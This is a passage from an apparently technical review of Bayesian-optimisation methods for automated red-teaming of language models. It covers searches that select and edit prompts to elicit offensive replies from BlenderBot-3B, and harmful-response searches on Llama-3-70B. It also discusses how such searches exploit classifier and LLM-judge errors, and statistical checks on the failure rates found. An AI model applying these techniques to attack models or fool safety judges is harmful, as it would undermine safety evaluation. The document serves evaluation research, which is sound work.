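The search fills each batch of ten from the 200 candidates with the highest expected improvement. It takes the best one first, then repeatedly adds the candidate that most increases the determinant of the batch's posterior covariance matrix. This is a greedy version of a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items.

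For two prompts with posterior standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the determinant is σ⁴(1 − ρ²). Two paraphrases with a correlation of 0.9 therefore have a determinant 19% as large as that of an uncorrelated pair. Unlike the batch upper confidence bound described earlier, the determinant does not depend on the predicted scores. Those scores affect only which prompts enter the top 200 and which prompt is chosen first.

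Lee and colleagues fit the surrogate to at most 1,000 of the tested prompts, because fitting a Gaussian process to 20,000 scores would take 8,000 times as many operations as fitting one to 1,000. They start with a random prompt and repeatedly add the one least similar to those already chosen. If they have tested more than 10,000 prompts, they first draw 10,000 at random and choose the subset from those. The subset covers a wide range of the tested prompts but tends to leave out close neighbours, including those around a cluster of hits, where small differences may matter most.

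### One Gaussian process to select, another to edit

The simpler version only selects prompts from a fixed pool. A second version also replaces up to three words in each selected prompt. A language model proposes up to 40 replacements for each word, and the method considers at most 20 words per prompt. Even with these limits, there are about 73 million ways to replace exactly three words in a 20-word prompt, so checking every edit is impractical.

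Lee and colleagues use two Gaussian processes. The selector predicts how high a pool prompt could score after editing, and is trained on pairs of original prompts and their edited versions' scores. The editor predicts the score of a particular text. After the selector chooses a prompt, the search uses the editor to find the best single replacement, keeps it, and repeats this twice more. This takes at most 2,400 predictions per prompt but only one query to the target model.

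Greedy editing can miss words that work only in combination, much as the ascent in probabilistic reparameterisation can get stuck because the probabilities are separate. But it lets the search try prompts outside the pool while staying close to text that a person or language model has already written.

### Results on BlenderBot-3B

The main experiments tested BlenderBot-3B, an older chatbot with about three billion parameters, with a limit of 20,000 queries. One pool held a million questions written by the language model Bloom, and another held 116,000 lines from ConvAI2, a set of human conversations. The baselines included a small language model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to write prompts like the hits in the pool.

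| Method | Hit rate, Bloom pool | Self-BLEU of hits, Bloom pool | Hit rate, ConvAI2 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.8% | 51.6 | 1.1% |
| Bayesian selection | 10.3% | 50.8 | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned prompt writer | 12.0% | 58.9 | 16.4% |
| Bayesian selection and editing | 39.1% | 48.6 | 44.0% |

On the Bloom pool, Bayesian selection found about 2,060 hits, while random selection found 160. The fine-tuned prompt writer did better than Bayesian selection on all five pools, but its training used the target model's responses to the entire pool, which gave it an advantage and took a million extra queries on Bloom. Its hits were also more alike than those found by Bayesian selection.

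On ConvAI2, no acquisition function could have given selecting prompts from the pool the highest hit rate. BlenderBot-3B always gave the same response to a given prompt in these tests, so a prompt was either always a hit or never one. If 1.1% of the 116,000 prompts were hits, the pool contained about 1,300 of them, and even a perfect search would have had a hit rate of only 6.4% over 20,000 queries. Bayesian selection found about two thirds of the hits in the pool. The prompt writer and the editing search could create hits that were not in the pool.

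The surrogate was not always the main source of success. Lee and colleagues also ranked prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves were, which requires no queries to the target model. On a pool written by OPT-66B, this ranking reached 41.5%, against 11.4% for Bayesian selection. Giving the surrogate the same offensiveness score as an extra input raised Bayesian selection to 52.5%. On a pool of deliberately provocative human-written prompts, the ranking reached 57.2% and the surrogate with the extra input reached 57.5%.

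That ranking works partly because offensive prompts tend to draw offensive replies, and partly because the classifier reads the prompt along with the reply. When Lee and colleagues removed offensive prompts from the Bloom pool and allowed only inoffensive edits, the hit rate fell from 41.2% to 15.6% for the editing search with the extra input, and from 12.0% to 5.4% for the fine-tuned prompt writer. The lower rates are more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users might encounter.

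### Did the search exploit the classifier?

Lee and colleagues had crowd workers judge 500 randomly chosen test cases from each of three methods on ConvAI2, and counted a case as offensive if at least two of three workers said it was. One of the methods prompted a language model with high-scoring examples from the pool.

| Method | Flagged by the classifier | Offensive according to people | Both |
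|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and editing | 224 | 186 | 131 |
| Fine-tuned prompt writer | 89 | 48 | 25 |
| Writer prompted with examples | 55 | 48 | 21 |

People confirmed 58.5% of the editing search's hits, compared with 28.1% and 38.2% for the other two. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the search did not seriously overfit the classifier. But the share confirmed depends heavily on how common offensive responses are, and they were almost four times as common in the editing search.

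A better test is how often the classifier flagged cases that people considered acceptable. It wrongly flagged 30% of such cases from the editing search (93 of 314), compared with 14% from the fine-tuned writer and 8% from the writer prompted with examples. The search seems to have favoured prompts that caused classifier errors, although some of these cases may have been closer to the borderline. It also found more real failures, with 186 cases that people considered offensive against 48 for each baseline.

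### Success rate against variety

Changing one exploration setting can shift a search from finding varied successful prompts to finding successful prompts more often. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of a request and a way of framing it on Llama-3-70B. They chose each combination by Thompson sampling, with a small neural network as the surrogate, and compared two exploration settings with random choice over 10,000 trials.

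| Search | Successes | Distinct requests among them | Average similarity of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| More exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| More exploitation | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The exploiting search had nearly three times as many successes as the exploring one and used more than twice as many distinct framings, but it covered fewer distinct requests. Which search was more varied therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares about what the model will do or about which wordings make it do so.

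### Searching for a failure region

Another approach avoids class labels and similarity penalties by searching for the failure region, the set of all prompts with v(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold the evaluator picks. Within this region, a higher expected score does not make a prompt more valuable.

Statisticians call this level-set estimation. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) uses it to learn when a robot's actions succeed, and notes that learning the boundary of such a set differs from finding the maximum. The search works like ordinary Bayesian optimisation but returns a set. In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018), this set contains every input whose posterior probability of exceeding the threshold is above a chosen level.

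*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes three acquisition functions that suit this goal. The first uses confidence intervals to sort inputs into those above the threshold, those below it and those still undecided. The second, called the straddle rule, is similar but fixes the width of the intervals at 1.96 standard deviations on each side. It selects the input with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ − h|, where μ and σ are the model's predicted mean and standard deviation and h is the threshold. This favours uncertain inputs whose predicted values are near the threshold. The third selects the most uncertain input, regardless of the threshold.

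ProEval (Huang et al., April 2026), whose learned prior was described earlier, uses the upper confidence bound, μ + βσ, only as a filter. It discards every prompt whose bound is below the threshold, then queries the remaining prompt with the largest posterior variance.

The difference is easiest to see with four prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and β = 1.

| Prompt | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Chosen by |
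|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | ordinary UCB |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 | straddle rule |
| R | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | ProEval |
| S | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | largest uncertainty |

ProEval tests R, which has about a 20% chance of being in the failure region. It skips P, which is almost certainly a failure, because testing it would reveal little. Setting β to 0 keeps only prompts with at least a 50% chance of being in the region, so ProEval tests Q instead. Setting β to −1 keeps only P.

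The ranking produces variety because each query lowers the posterior variance of similar prompts. The search then moves to parts of the likely failure region that it has tested less. The representation limits how well this works. If it places two prompts close together but they fail for different reasons, testing one makes the search less likely to test the other.

The filter can also reject every prompt. Before any prompt has elicited a rare behaviour, for example, the prior mean might be 0 and the standard deviation 0.2. No prompt then passes a threshold of 0.5 unless β is at least 2.5. With a smaller β, the rule gives every candidate a value of zero, and the evaluator needs another way to choose.

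### ProEval's three strategies

The simplest strategy applies this rule to a fixed pool of prompts. It can't find failures outside the pool, which also limited selection on ConvAI2.

In the second strategy, a separate language model (the generator) writes new prompts. The search gives it the pool prompts with the highest acquisition values as examples of problems that AI models get wrong. The generator then writes a new problem that copies their pattern of reasoning, and the search tests the target model on it.

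New problems written this way often resemble the examples too closely. If the examples are about counting apples, the generator tends to write more problems about counting apples. The third strategy therefore sorts the pool into topics, chooses one, and prompts the generator to transfer the pattern of the examples to that topic.

A bandit rule called UCB1 chooses the topic. For each topic it computes

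average failure rate + √(2 log t / n),

where t is the number of queries so far and n is the number spent on that topic, and it picks the highest value. Suppose one topic has produced five failures in ten queries and another has produced none in two. After these 12 queries their values are 1.20 and 1.58, so the search returns to the topic without failures.

UCB1 explores heavily on a small budget. With 20 topics and 100 queries, a topic with a 60% failure rate would get less than twice as many queries as one with a 20% rate. This is close to querying the topics in turn, which covers every topic but does little to concentrate the search on those where the model fails most often.

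### What ProEval found

Huang and colleagues tested the strategies on problems in the style of two benchmarks, StrategyQA for yes-or-no reasoning and GSM8K for school arithmetic. The target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generator was Gemini 3 Pro, and each run had 100 queries. Some versions used raw text embeddings, and others used the trained embeddings described earlier ("adjusted" in the table).

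| Method | Failure rate, StrategyQA | Diversity, StrategyQA | Failure rate, GSM8K | Diversity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, ProEval, raw | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Generator without examples | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Generator, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Generator, ProEval examples, raw | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
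| Generator, ProEval examples, adjusted | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.72 |
| With topics, raw | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |
| With topics, adjusted | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.73 |

On StrategyQA, the raw versions show a trade-off between failure rate and diversity. The failure rate falls from 48.0% with the pool to 40.3% with generation and 26.0% with topics, while diversity rises. GSM8K does not show this trade-off, since the version with topics has the highest failure rate of all.

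On StrategyQA, the raw version with topics found fewer failures than a generator that wrote questions without any examples, and the two adjusted versions beat that baseline by less than three percentage points. These gaps may be noise. Huang and colleagues describe ten runs, but every failure rate in this comparison ends in .0, .3 or .7, which suggests averages over three runs of 100 queries. If each method had only 300 queries, each gap has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

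The comparison with random examples tests whether the surrogate's choices matter. On StrategyQA, where the two methods gave the generator almost the same instructions, the failure rate was 22.3% with random examples and 40.3% with examples chosen by ProEval. The gain on GSM8K was proportionally larger, from 6.3% to 27.7%, but it could come from the choice of examples, the instructions or both, because only ProEval's published instructions included a direction to mimic the examples' pattern of reasoning.

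The diversity score is less informative than it looks. It averages how evenly the prompts cover the topics and how widely their embeddings spread. Huang and colleagues halve an embedding quantity that is already limited to 1, so that part can't exceed 0.5 and the total can't exceed 0.75. Most of the generating methods are too close to that ceiling for the score to separate them. The embedding part also uses 100 prompts per method, but random generation on GSM8K produced about seven failures per run, or fewer than 100 even in ten runs. At least for that method, the score must include prompts that the target model answered correctly. The score also measures variety in the questions, which can all expose the same weakness.

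### Other target models

The advantage was more consistent on four other target models, again with Gemini 3 Pro as the generator. The table compares the generator without examples to the adjusted version with topics.

| Target model | StrategyQA, ProEval | StrategyQA, baseline | GSM8K, ProEval | GSM8K, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 20.5% | 57.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 44.2% | 15.2% | 42.5% | 12.1% |
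| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 30.3% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.6% | 8.3% | 20.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.9% | 5.1% | 16.8% | 3.2% |

On GPT-5, ProEval found 3.7 times as many StrategyQA failures as the baseline, 18.9% against 5.1%. On GSM8K, however, generating from ProEval's examples without topics did better than either version with topics on four of the five models, and reached 20.5% on GPT-5.

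Huang and colleagues write that their methods beat the baseline on all five models, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the raw version with topics reached only 26.0%, below the baseline's 30.3%. That baseline figure is odd, because the baseline doesn't adapt to the target model, so its questions should be about equally hard for every model. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently failed on more of them than Gemma 3 27B, which did worse than Gemini under every guided method. ProEval's weak result on StrategyQA may therefore partly reflect an unusually high baseline.

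### Are the failure rates lower bounds?

The generator also supplies the reference answer for each problem it writes, and ProEval records a failure when the target model's answer differs. If the reference answer is wrong, ProEval records a false failure when the target model is right and misses a real one when the target model makes the same mistake.

Four of ProEval's authors checked 80 randomly chosen questions by solving them independently. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were correct on 72. The other eight questions turned out as follows:

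- On five, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so ProEval missed a failure.
- On two, it gave a different wrong answer, so ProEval correctly recorded a failure.
- On one yes-or-no question, it gave the correct answer with flawed reasoning, so ProEval recorded a failure although the answer was right.

This sample therefore contained four more wrong answers than were recorded. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds on the true rates, reasoning that a weaker model will probably fail wherever a stronger one does.

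The sample supports the narrower conclusion that ProEval undercounted failures for this pair of models. Only six of the 80 questions changed the count, with five raising it and one lowering it. If both kinds of error were equally common, five or more of the six would raise the count 11% of the time.

The claim is also doubtful for other target models. Let r be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer. Among those questions, let c be the share that the target model answers correctly and s the share on which it repeats the generator's mistake. Then

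recorded failure rate − true failure rate = r·(c − s).

In the sample, r was 0.10, c was 1/8 and s was 5/8, so the recorded rate was 5 points too low. The recorded rate would be too high if c were larger than s, which could happen with a target model that is as strong as the generator, or with one that comes from another company and makes different mistakes. If GPT-5 had answered correctly every time Gemini 3 Pro was wrong, and r were still 0.10, 10 of the 18.9 points on StrategyQA would be false failures. The study did not check GPT-5's answers, or the experiments in which weaker models, such as Gemma 3 27B, wrote the questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those experiments the generator was weaker than the target, so the argument about stronger generators supports the opposite conclusion.

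Huang and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods remain valid because every method uses the same generator. That holds only if the generator makes mistakes equally often under each method. It probably makes more under the guided methods, which use it to produce harder problems, and the check does not report separate error rates for each method.

Some generated problems have no correct answer. One published example of a GSM8K failure gives Peter's age as 40 and asks for Quinton's. One condition is that Peter's age five years from now is double Quinton's age three years ago, which makes Quinton 25½. Another is that Quinton's age is half of Peter's age when Quinton was born, which makes Quinton 13⅓. A target model can't answer this correctly, so its failure isn't evidence about its arithmetic. A search that rewards recorded failures will tend to favour such problems, just as Bayesian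 red teaming favoured prompts that fooled its classifier. Before reporting a failure rate, an evaluator should have someone solve the problems in a random sample of the recorded failures and discard those that are contradictory or have a wrong reference answer.

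## What happens as the prompt space grows

A prompt of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and a search with a million queries would test one in 100 trillion. The choice of candidate prompts therefore limits what a search can find.

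Suppose a generator writes prompts independently and 0.8% of them always elicit the behaviour. A set of 20 prompts has a 15% chance of containing at least one of these, a set of 100 has a 55% chance and a set of 500 has a 98% chance. In practice, each added prompt helps less than this, because prompts generated from the same few examples resemble one another.

Candidate prompts may also resemble the examples too closely. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) compared paraphrases of a question by their distance in the model's internal representation. The paraphrase on which the model did worst tended to be further from the original than two paraphrases typically are from each other. The comparison measured task performance, but if misbehaviour follows the same pattern, a set built close to known prompts will miss some of the most revealing ones.

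Enlarging the candidate set uses no queries, but the same query budget then covers a smaller share of it. This reduces the chance of finding the best prompt much more than the chance of finding one that works. Suppose the evaluator tests 250 different candidates at random, and 0.8% of the set works. With 500 candidates, four of which work, the chance of finding at least one is 94%. With 5,000 candidates, 40 of which work, it is still 87%. But the chance of testing the single best candidate falls from 50% to 5%. A search for the best prompt in a large set therefore depends much more on the surrogate's predictions for untested prompts.

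### Distance and dimension

Those predictions rely on distances between vectors, which become less informative as the number of dimensions, D, grows. The average squared distance between two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 is D/6, so typical distances grow with √D. The table shows the correlation at a typical distance under the kernel used earlier, exp(−d²/ℓ²).

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Correlation with ℓ = 1 | Correlation with ℓ = √(D/2) |
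|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 2.89 | 0.0002 | 0.72 |

With 50 dimensions and a fixed length scale, one prompt's score barely helps predict the scores of most other prompts. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) describes how the surrogate's mean and standard deviation return to their prior values far from the tried points, which makes the acquisition function flat there. Most untried prompts then have nearly the same upper confidence bound, so the search chooses among them more or less at random.

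Papenmeier and colleagues also found that fitting the length scale can fail without warning. Software usually adjusts ℓ in small steps that raise the marginal likelihood. If ℓ starts too short for the distances between points, the likelihood's slope is practically zero and ℓ doesn't move. In a test with 1,000 dimensions and ten observations, ℓ stayed at its starting value of 0.69. An evaluator who doesn't check for this could mistake the software's default ℓ for information about the prompts.

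A longer length scale ℓ can help a great deal. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) scaled the prior on ℓ with the number of dimensions. This let standard Bayesian optimisation clearly outperform specialised methods on several high-dimensional problems, so Frazier's limit of about twenty dimensions now looks too strict. The last column of the table shows why scaling helps.

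However, a long length scale suits only scores that change gradually with distance. Distances also become more alike as D grows. For random points, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of its mean in two dimensions but 17% in 50. The tried prompt nearest to an untried one is then not much closer than the rest, so the surrogate has little basis for predicting different scores for different untried prompts.

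On problems with about 1,000 dimensions, Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results to local search rather than to an accurate surrogate. Successful methods create new points by changing about 20 coordinates of the best points found so far. In an elicitation search, this approach, like a trust region, has no good starting point until a prompt succeeds.

Prompts don't fill a cube evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide. For instance, the candidates that Zhang and colleagues derive from twenty examples vary in at most 19 dimensions. An evaluator can measure the effect directly with the method in *SAGE*. For pairs of prompts about distance d apart, the method computes half the average squared difference between their scores, then fits a curve in which correlation falls as exp(−d/a). If the nearest tried prompt is typically 3a from a new candidate, the correlation between their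 scores is only 0.05, and the surrogate can contribute little.

More dimensions also weaken the regret guarantee for upper confidence bounds, because there is more to learn from the queries. In the earlier example with ten features and 200 queries, the information gain was at most 22 and the bound on the average regret was 0.93. With 50 features, the information gain is at most 71 and the bound is 1.66, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 0.1 would take about 350,000 queries with 50 features, compared with 63,000 with ten.

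### More candidates on the same budget

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates N and the budget T together on two tasks. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read credit card transactions in groups of ten and marked the fraudulent ones. In the other, it looked for water pump failures in sensor data. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are real anomalies) and recall (the share of real anomalies that are flagged).

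They compared their modified upper confidence bound with optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA). OCBA has no surrogate model, so it estimates each prompt's score separately, and it gives more queries to prompts whose scores are noisy or close to the best. Each cell shows the surrogate method's score first and OCBA's second.

| Candidates | Fraud, T = 50 | Fraud, T = 250 | Pump, T = 50 | Pump, T = 250 |
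|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.62 |

With 20 candidates, OCBA did slightly better on fraud at every budget. A budget of 250 allows more than 12 queries per prompt, so there is little need to predict one prompt's score from another's. The surrogate method scored highest with 200 candidates and 250 queries, reaching 0.83 against OCBA's 0.73. Judging by the reported standard deviations, a single surrogate search would beat a single OCBA search about 99% of the time in that setting. On the pump data, with the same number of candidates and queries, it would win only about 72% of the time.

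Part of the surrogate method's lead may come from having more prompts to choose from. OCBA queries each prompt several times before comparing them, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a random subset of at most T/3 candidates. With a budget of T = 250, that was 83 prompts, while the surrogate method could choose from all 200 or 500. The experiment therefore doesn't separate this advantage from the benefit of sharing information between prompts.

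OCBA's fraud score also rose from 0.68 to 0.73 when the set grew from 100 to 200 prompts, although it considered 83 prompts both times. Either the added prompts were better on average, or chance alone can produce differences of 0.05.

Going from 200 to 500 candidates brought no further gain on either task. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score available in each set by running its prompts on the whole dataset. This maximum kept rising with N, but more and more slowly, and it rose less for the pump task than for the fraud task. The number of queries per candidate fell from 1.25 to 0.5. A larger set therefore contains slightly better prompts, but they are harder to find.

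For small candidate sets, adding candidates can help more than adding queries. On fraud, the surrogate method scored 0.64 with 100 candidates and 50 queries, but 0.62 with 20 candidates and 250 queries. On the pump data, the larger set with fewer queries scored lower, at 0.60 against 0.62.

With 500 candidates and 250 queries, the surrogate did better than OCBA on both tasks with each of four target models, so its lead was not specific to Claude. But the tasks were scored by F1, which is graded, and most of these prompts worked to some degree. When the target behaviour is rare, the surrogate has no signal to generalise from until a prompt succeeds, so its early advantage would probably be smaller.

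### A theorem for growing candidate sets

The consistency proof described earlier keeps the candidate set fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, as N goes to infinity, the expected score of the returned prompt converges to the highest value attainable in the autoencoder's latent space.

The theorem considers a separate search for each N. The search stops when every candidate satisfies

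σ(z) + 2/√(n + 1) ≤ ς,

where σ(z) is its posterior standard deviation, n is the number of queries it has received, and ς is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The proof has four steps.

1. The expansion eventually places candidates in every region of the latent space, however small, so the best candidate's expected score approaches the highest attainable value.
2. When the search stops, the second term in the stopping rule guarantees that every candidate has received at least 4/ς² − 1 queries.
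3. With more candidates, the largest error among their average scores tends to grow, roughly in proportion to √(log N). The theorem therefore requires ς²·log(N + 1) to go to zero. The number of queries per candidate then grows faster than log N, and the largest error vanishes.
4. If no average is off by more than E, the prompt with the highest average is within 2E of the best candidate.

The theorem assumes exact posterior moments, exact maximisation of the acquisition function, and independent normal noise whose variance stays below a common limit. It also assumes that the score has an upper limit and no isolated peaks, meaning that if one vector scores above a given level, all vectors close enough to it must do so too. The last condition is probably mild, since a deterministic decoder usually turns nearby vectors into the same text.

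The first step is much harder to satisfy because it relies on the simplified expansion described earlier, with noise in all 3,584 dimensions. Even splitting each dimension in half gives about 10¹⁰⁷⁹ regions, and candidates made from twenty examples can never reach most of them.

The theorem also requires far more queries than a realistic budget allows. For a tolerance of 0.2, it requires at least 99 queries per candidate, or 49,500 for a set of 500, whereas the experiment used 250 queries. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to decide how many candidates to create for a given budget. The experiment suggests creating more than 20, and perhaps not many more than the number of queries, but it covers only two tasks.

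### Searching beyond the list

An evaluator can also reserve part of the budget for refinement, which searches for vectors outside the candidate list. In the earlier tests on optimisation problems, reserving 200 of 1,000 calls raised accuracy by about four percentage points for both target models.

It is unclear which problems benefited most from refinement. With Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy rose most on hard problems, from 12.2% to 19.8%, and least on easy ones, from 55.2% to 57.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose least on hard problems, from 8.3% to 10.7%. The whole dataset has only 100 problems, so a few answers could account for these differences.

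Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain how refinement can work in such a large space. The refinement surrogate first maps each latent vector to D* numbers. Suppose the search queries I new vectors. Once all the scores are in, the posterior variances at those vectors add up to at most D* times the largest noise variance. The average variance is therefore at most

(largest noise variance) · D*/I.

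With a noise variance of 0.05, 200 new vectors and D* = 10, the average variance is at most 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. With D* = 50, the limit on the standard deviation rises to 0.11. The bound doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions (3,584), but it covers only vectors that the search has already queried and takes the learned mapping as given. If the mapping omits a feature that affects the score, the surrogate's predictions can be wrong even when their variance is low.

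### Why the winning score is too high

The accuracies for refinement come from problems that the search had not used. This matters because a search picks the prompt with the highest score, and that score probably reflects luck as well as quality (the winner's curse). Monte Carlo error inflates the highest acquisition value in the same way.

Hu and Tang (2026) give a formula for its size in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose 16 prompts have elicitation probabilities that average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the evaluator scores ten responses to each as 0 or 1.

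1. Each observed average has a noise standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145.
2. The observed averages therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.145²) = 0.153.
3. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner's observed average is about 1.77 × 0.153 = 0.27 above the mean, at 0.57.
4. Only 0.05²/0.153², or 11%, of this lead is real. The winner's true elicitation probability is about 0.33.

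The winning score is therefore about 0.24 too high. With 500 candidates, 1.77 becomes 3.04, and the winner scores 77% when its true success rate is about 35%. Enlarging the set therefore improves the chosen prompt slightly but inflates its score much more.

New queries using the winning prompt remove the bias, provided the evaluator doesn't also use them to choose between prompts. With 100 new queries, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.05. Turning off the target model's randomness is not enough to remove the bias if the evaluator tests each prompt as a wrapper around a sample of requests. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the bias comes from choosing and evaluating a prompt on the same data, even if the model's answers never vary.

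In principle, the surrogate's posterior mean corrects for luck by pulling high scores towards the average, but only if the prior and noise variance are right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies in which a fitted model both selects a policy and estimates its benefit. It finds that accurate predictions and good calibration are not enough to rule out spurious gains.

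Hu and Tang measured the effect in MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose among a fixed set of proposed instructions. In one task, the target model sorted bank customers' requests into categories. With 16 validation items, the chosen prompts appeared to gain 5 points on the validation scores, but on 600 new items they were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt. In a second task, sorting questions by type, increasing the number of validation items from 16 to 256 raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points and made the estimated gain more accurate.

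They also studied simpler searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction and kept any version that scored better. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so measuring small improvements takes a few hundred new items.

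Gains can be real despite the winner's curse. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimised a prompt on 24 tasks and then tested it on 500 others. The score on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear gain, though smaller than the one on the original 24.

### Prompts that fool the judge

New queries don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts draw responses that the judge always wrongly flags. A set of 20 harmless prompts has an 18% chance of containing at least one of these, and a set of 500 has a 99% chance.

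*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a typical error of this kind. A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Such leniency is consistent, so an optimiser can exploit it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic judges on the output of five methods for eliciting harmful responses. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful responses from the false positives. For one of them, the probability of ranking a harmful response above a false positive ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the methods, where guessing gives 0.5. An evaluator faces the same task when sorting flagged responses after a search. These figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary responses, where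 most refusals are easy to recognise.

Heavy sampling made the judge's false positives a bigger problem. One of the methods tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. People also did not consistently rate the responses as more harmful as the optimisation went on.

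*All you need to break LLMs...* reached a more favourable result for optimisation.

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful…* (2026), people checked the responses that the judge had flagged. Correcting for false positives lowered the success rates, but the optimised search still produced clearly more harmful responses than the method it started from. An imperfect judge can therefore guide a search to real failures, even though it overcounts them.

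*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If a share p of flagged responses is real and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k is real is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2, this chance is 20% for one response and 89% for ten. But ten responses to the same prompt may all fool the judge for the same reason, in which case the chance stays close to 20%. Responses to clearly different prompts are better evidence.

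The evaluator should also use a second judge that played no part in the search. *REPRO* (2026), a red-teaming method, used one judge both to guide its search and to count successes. The search stopped as soon as the judge accepted a response, so any wrongly accepted response counted as a success. Re-scoring some of the accepted responses found no false positives, but *REPRO* acknowledges that this can't bound the share of false discoveries, because the judge being checked had selected the responses.

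For questions with a correct answer, the second judge can write its own answer first and then compare the two. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned while looking at the answer, but only 1.2% when it wrote its own first. Under optimisation, however, the search converged on the judge's answer, including its mistakes. A panel of judges can't replace the human check recommended earlier, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judges agreed almost unanimously on several behaviours and were still wrong.

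### What a confirmed prompt shows

A prompt that passes these checks proves that the target model can show the behaviour, and the new queries give an estimate of how often it does so for that prompt. That rate is not how often users will encounter the behaviour. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find cases too rare to occur in practice.

Suppose a prompt elicits the target behaviour 90% of the time, but only one user query in a trillion resembles it. At a billion queries a day, the behaviour would appear about once every three years. If the behaviour is dangerous, this rarity offers little protection against an attacker who can search for the prompt, because once they find it they can send it as often as they like.

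### What an empty search shows

Random sampling gives a simple bound when nothing turns up. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent random queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no hits in 250 random queries can say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below about 3/250, or 1.2%. This bound applies only to the collection the prompts were drawn from, so bounding the rate users will encounter requires a random sample of user prompts.

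The same rule works for checking a judge. If a person reads 30 randomly chosen hits and finds no false ones, probably fewer than 10% of all the hits are false.

If a Bayesian search finds no prompt that elicits the behaviour, the rule of three doesn't give a valid bound on the rate in the candidate set, because the acquisition function chose the prompts rather than random sampling. Suppose 40 of 500 candidates always elicit the behaviour, and all 40 lie close together. If the surrogate's length scale is too long, it may confidently predict failure in that region after a few failures nearby, and the search may make all 250 queries elsewhere. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.2% for a rate that is actually 8%.

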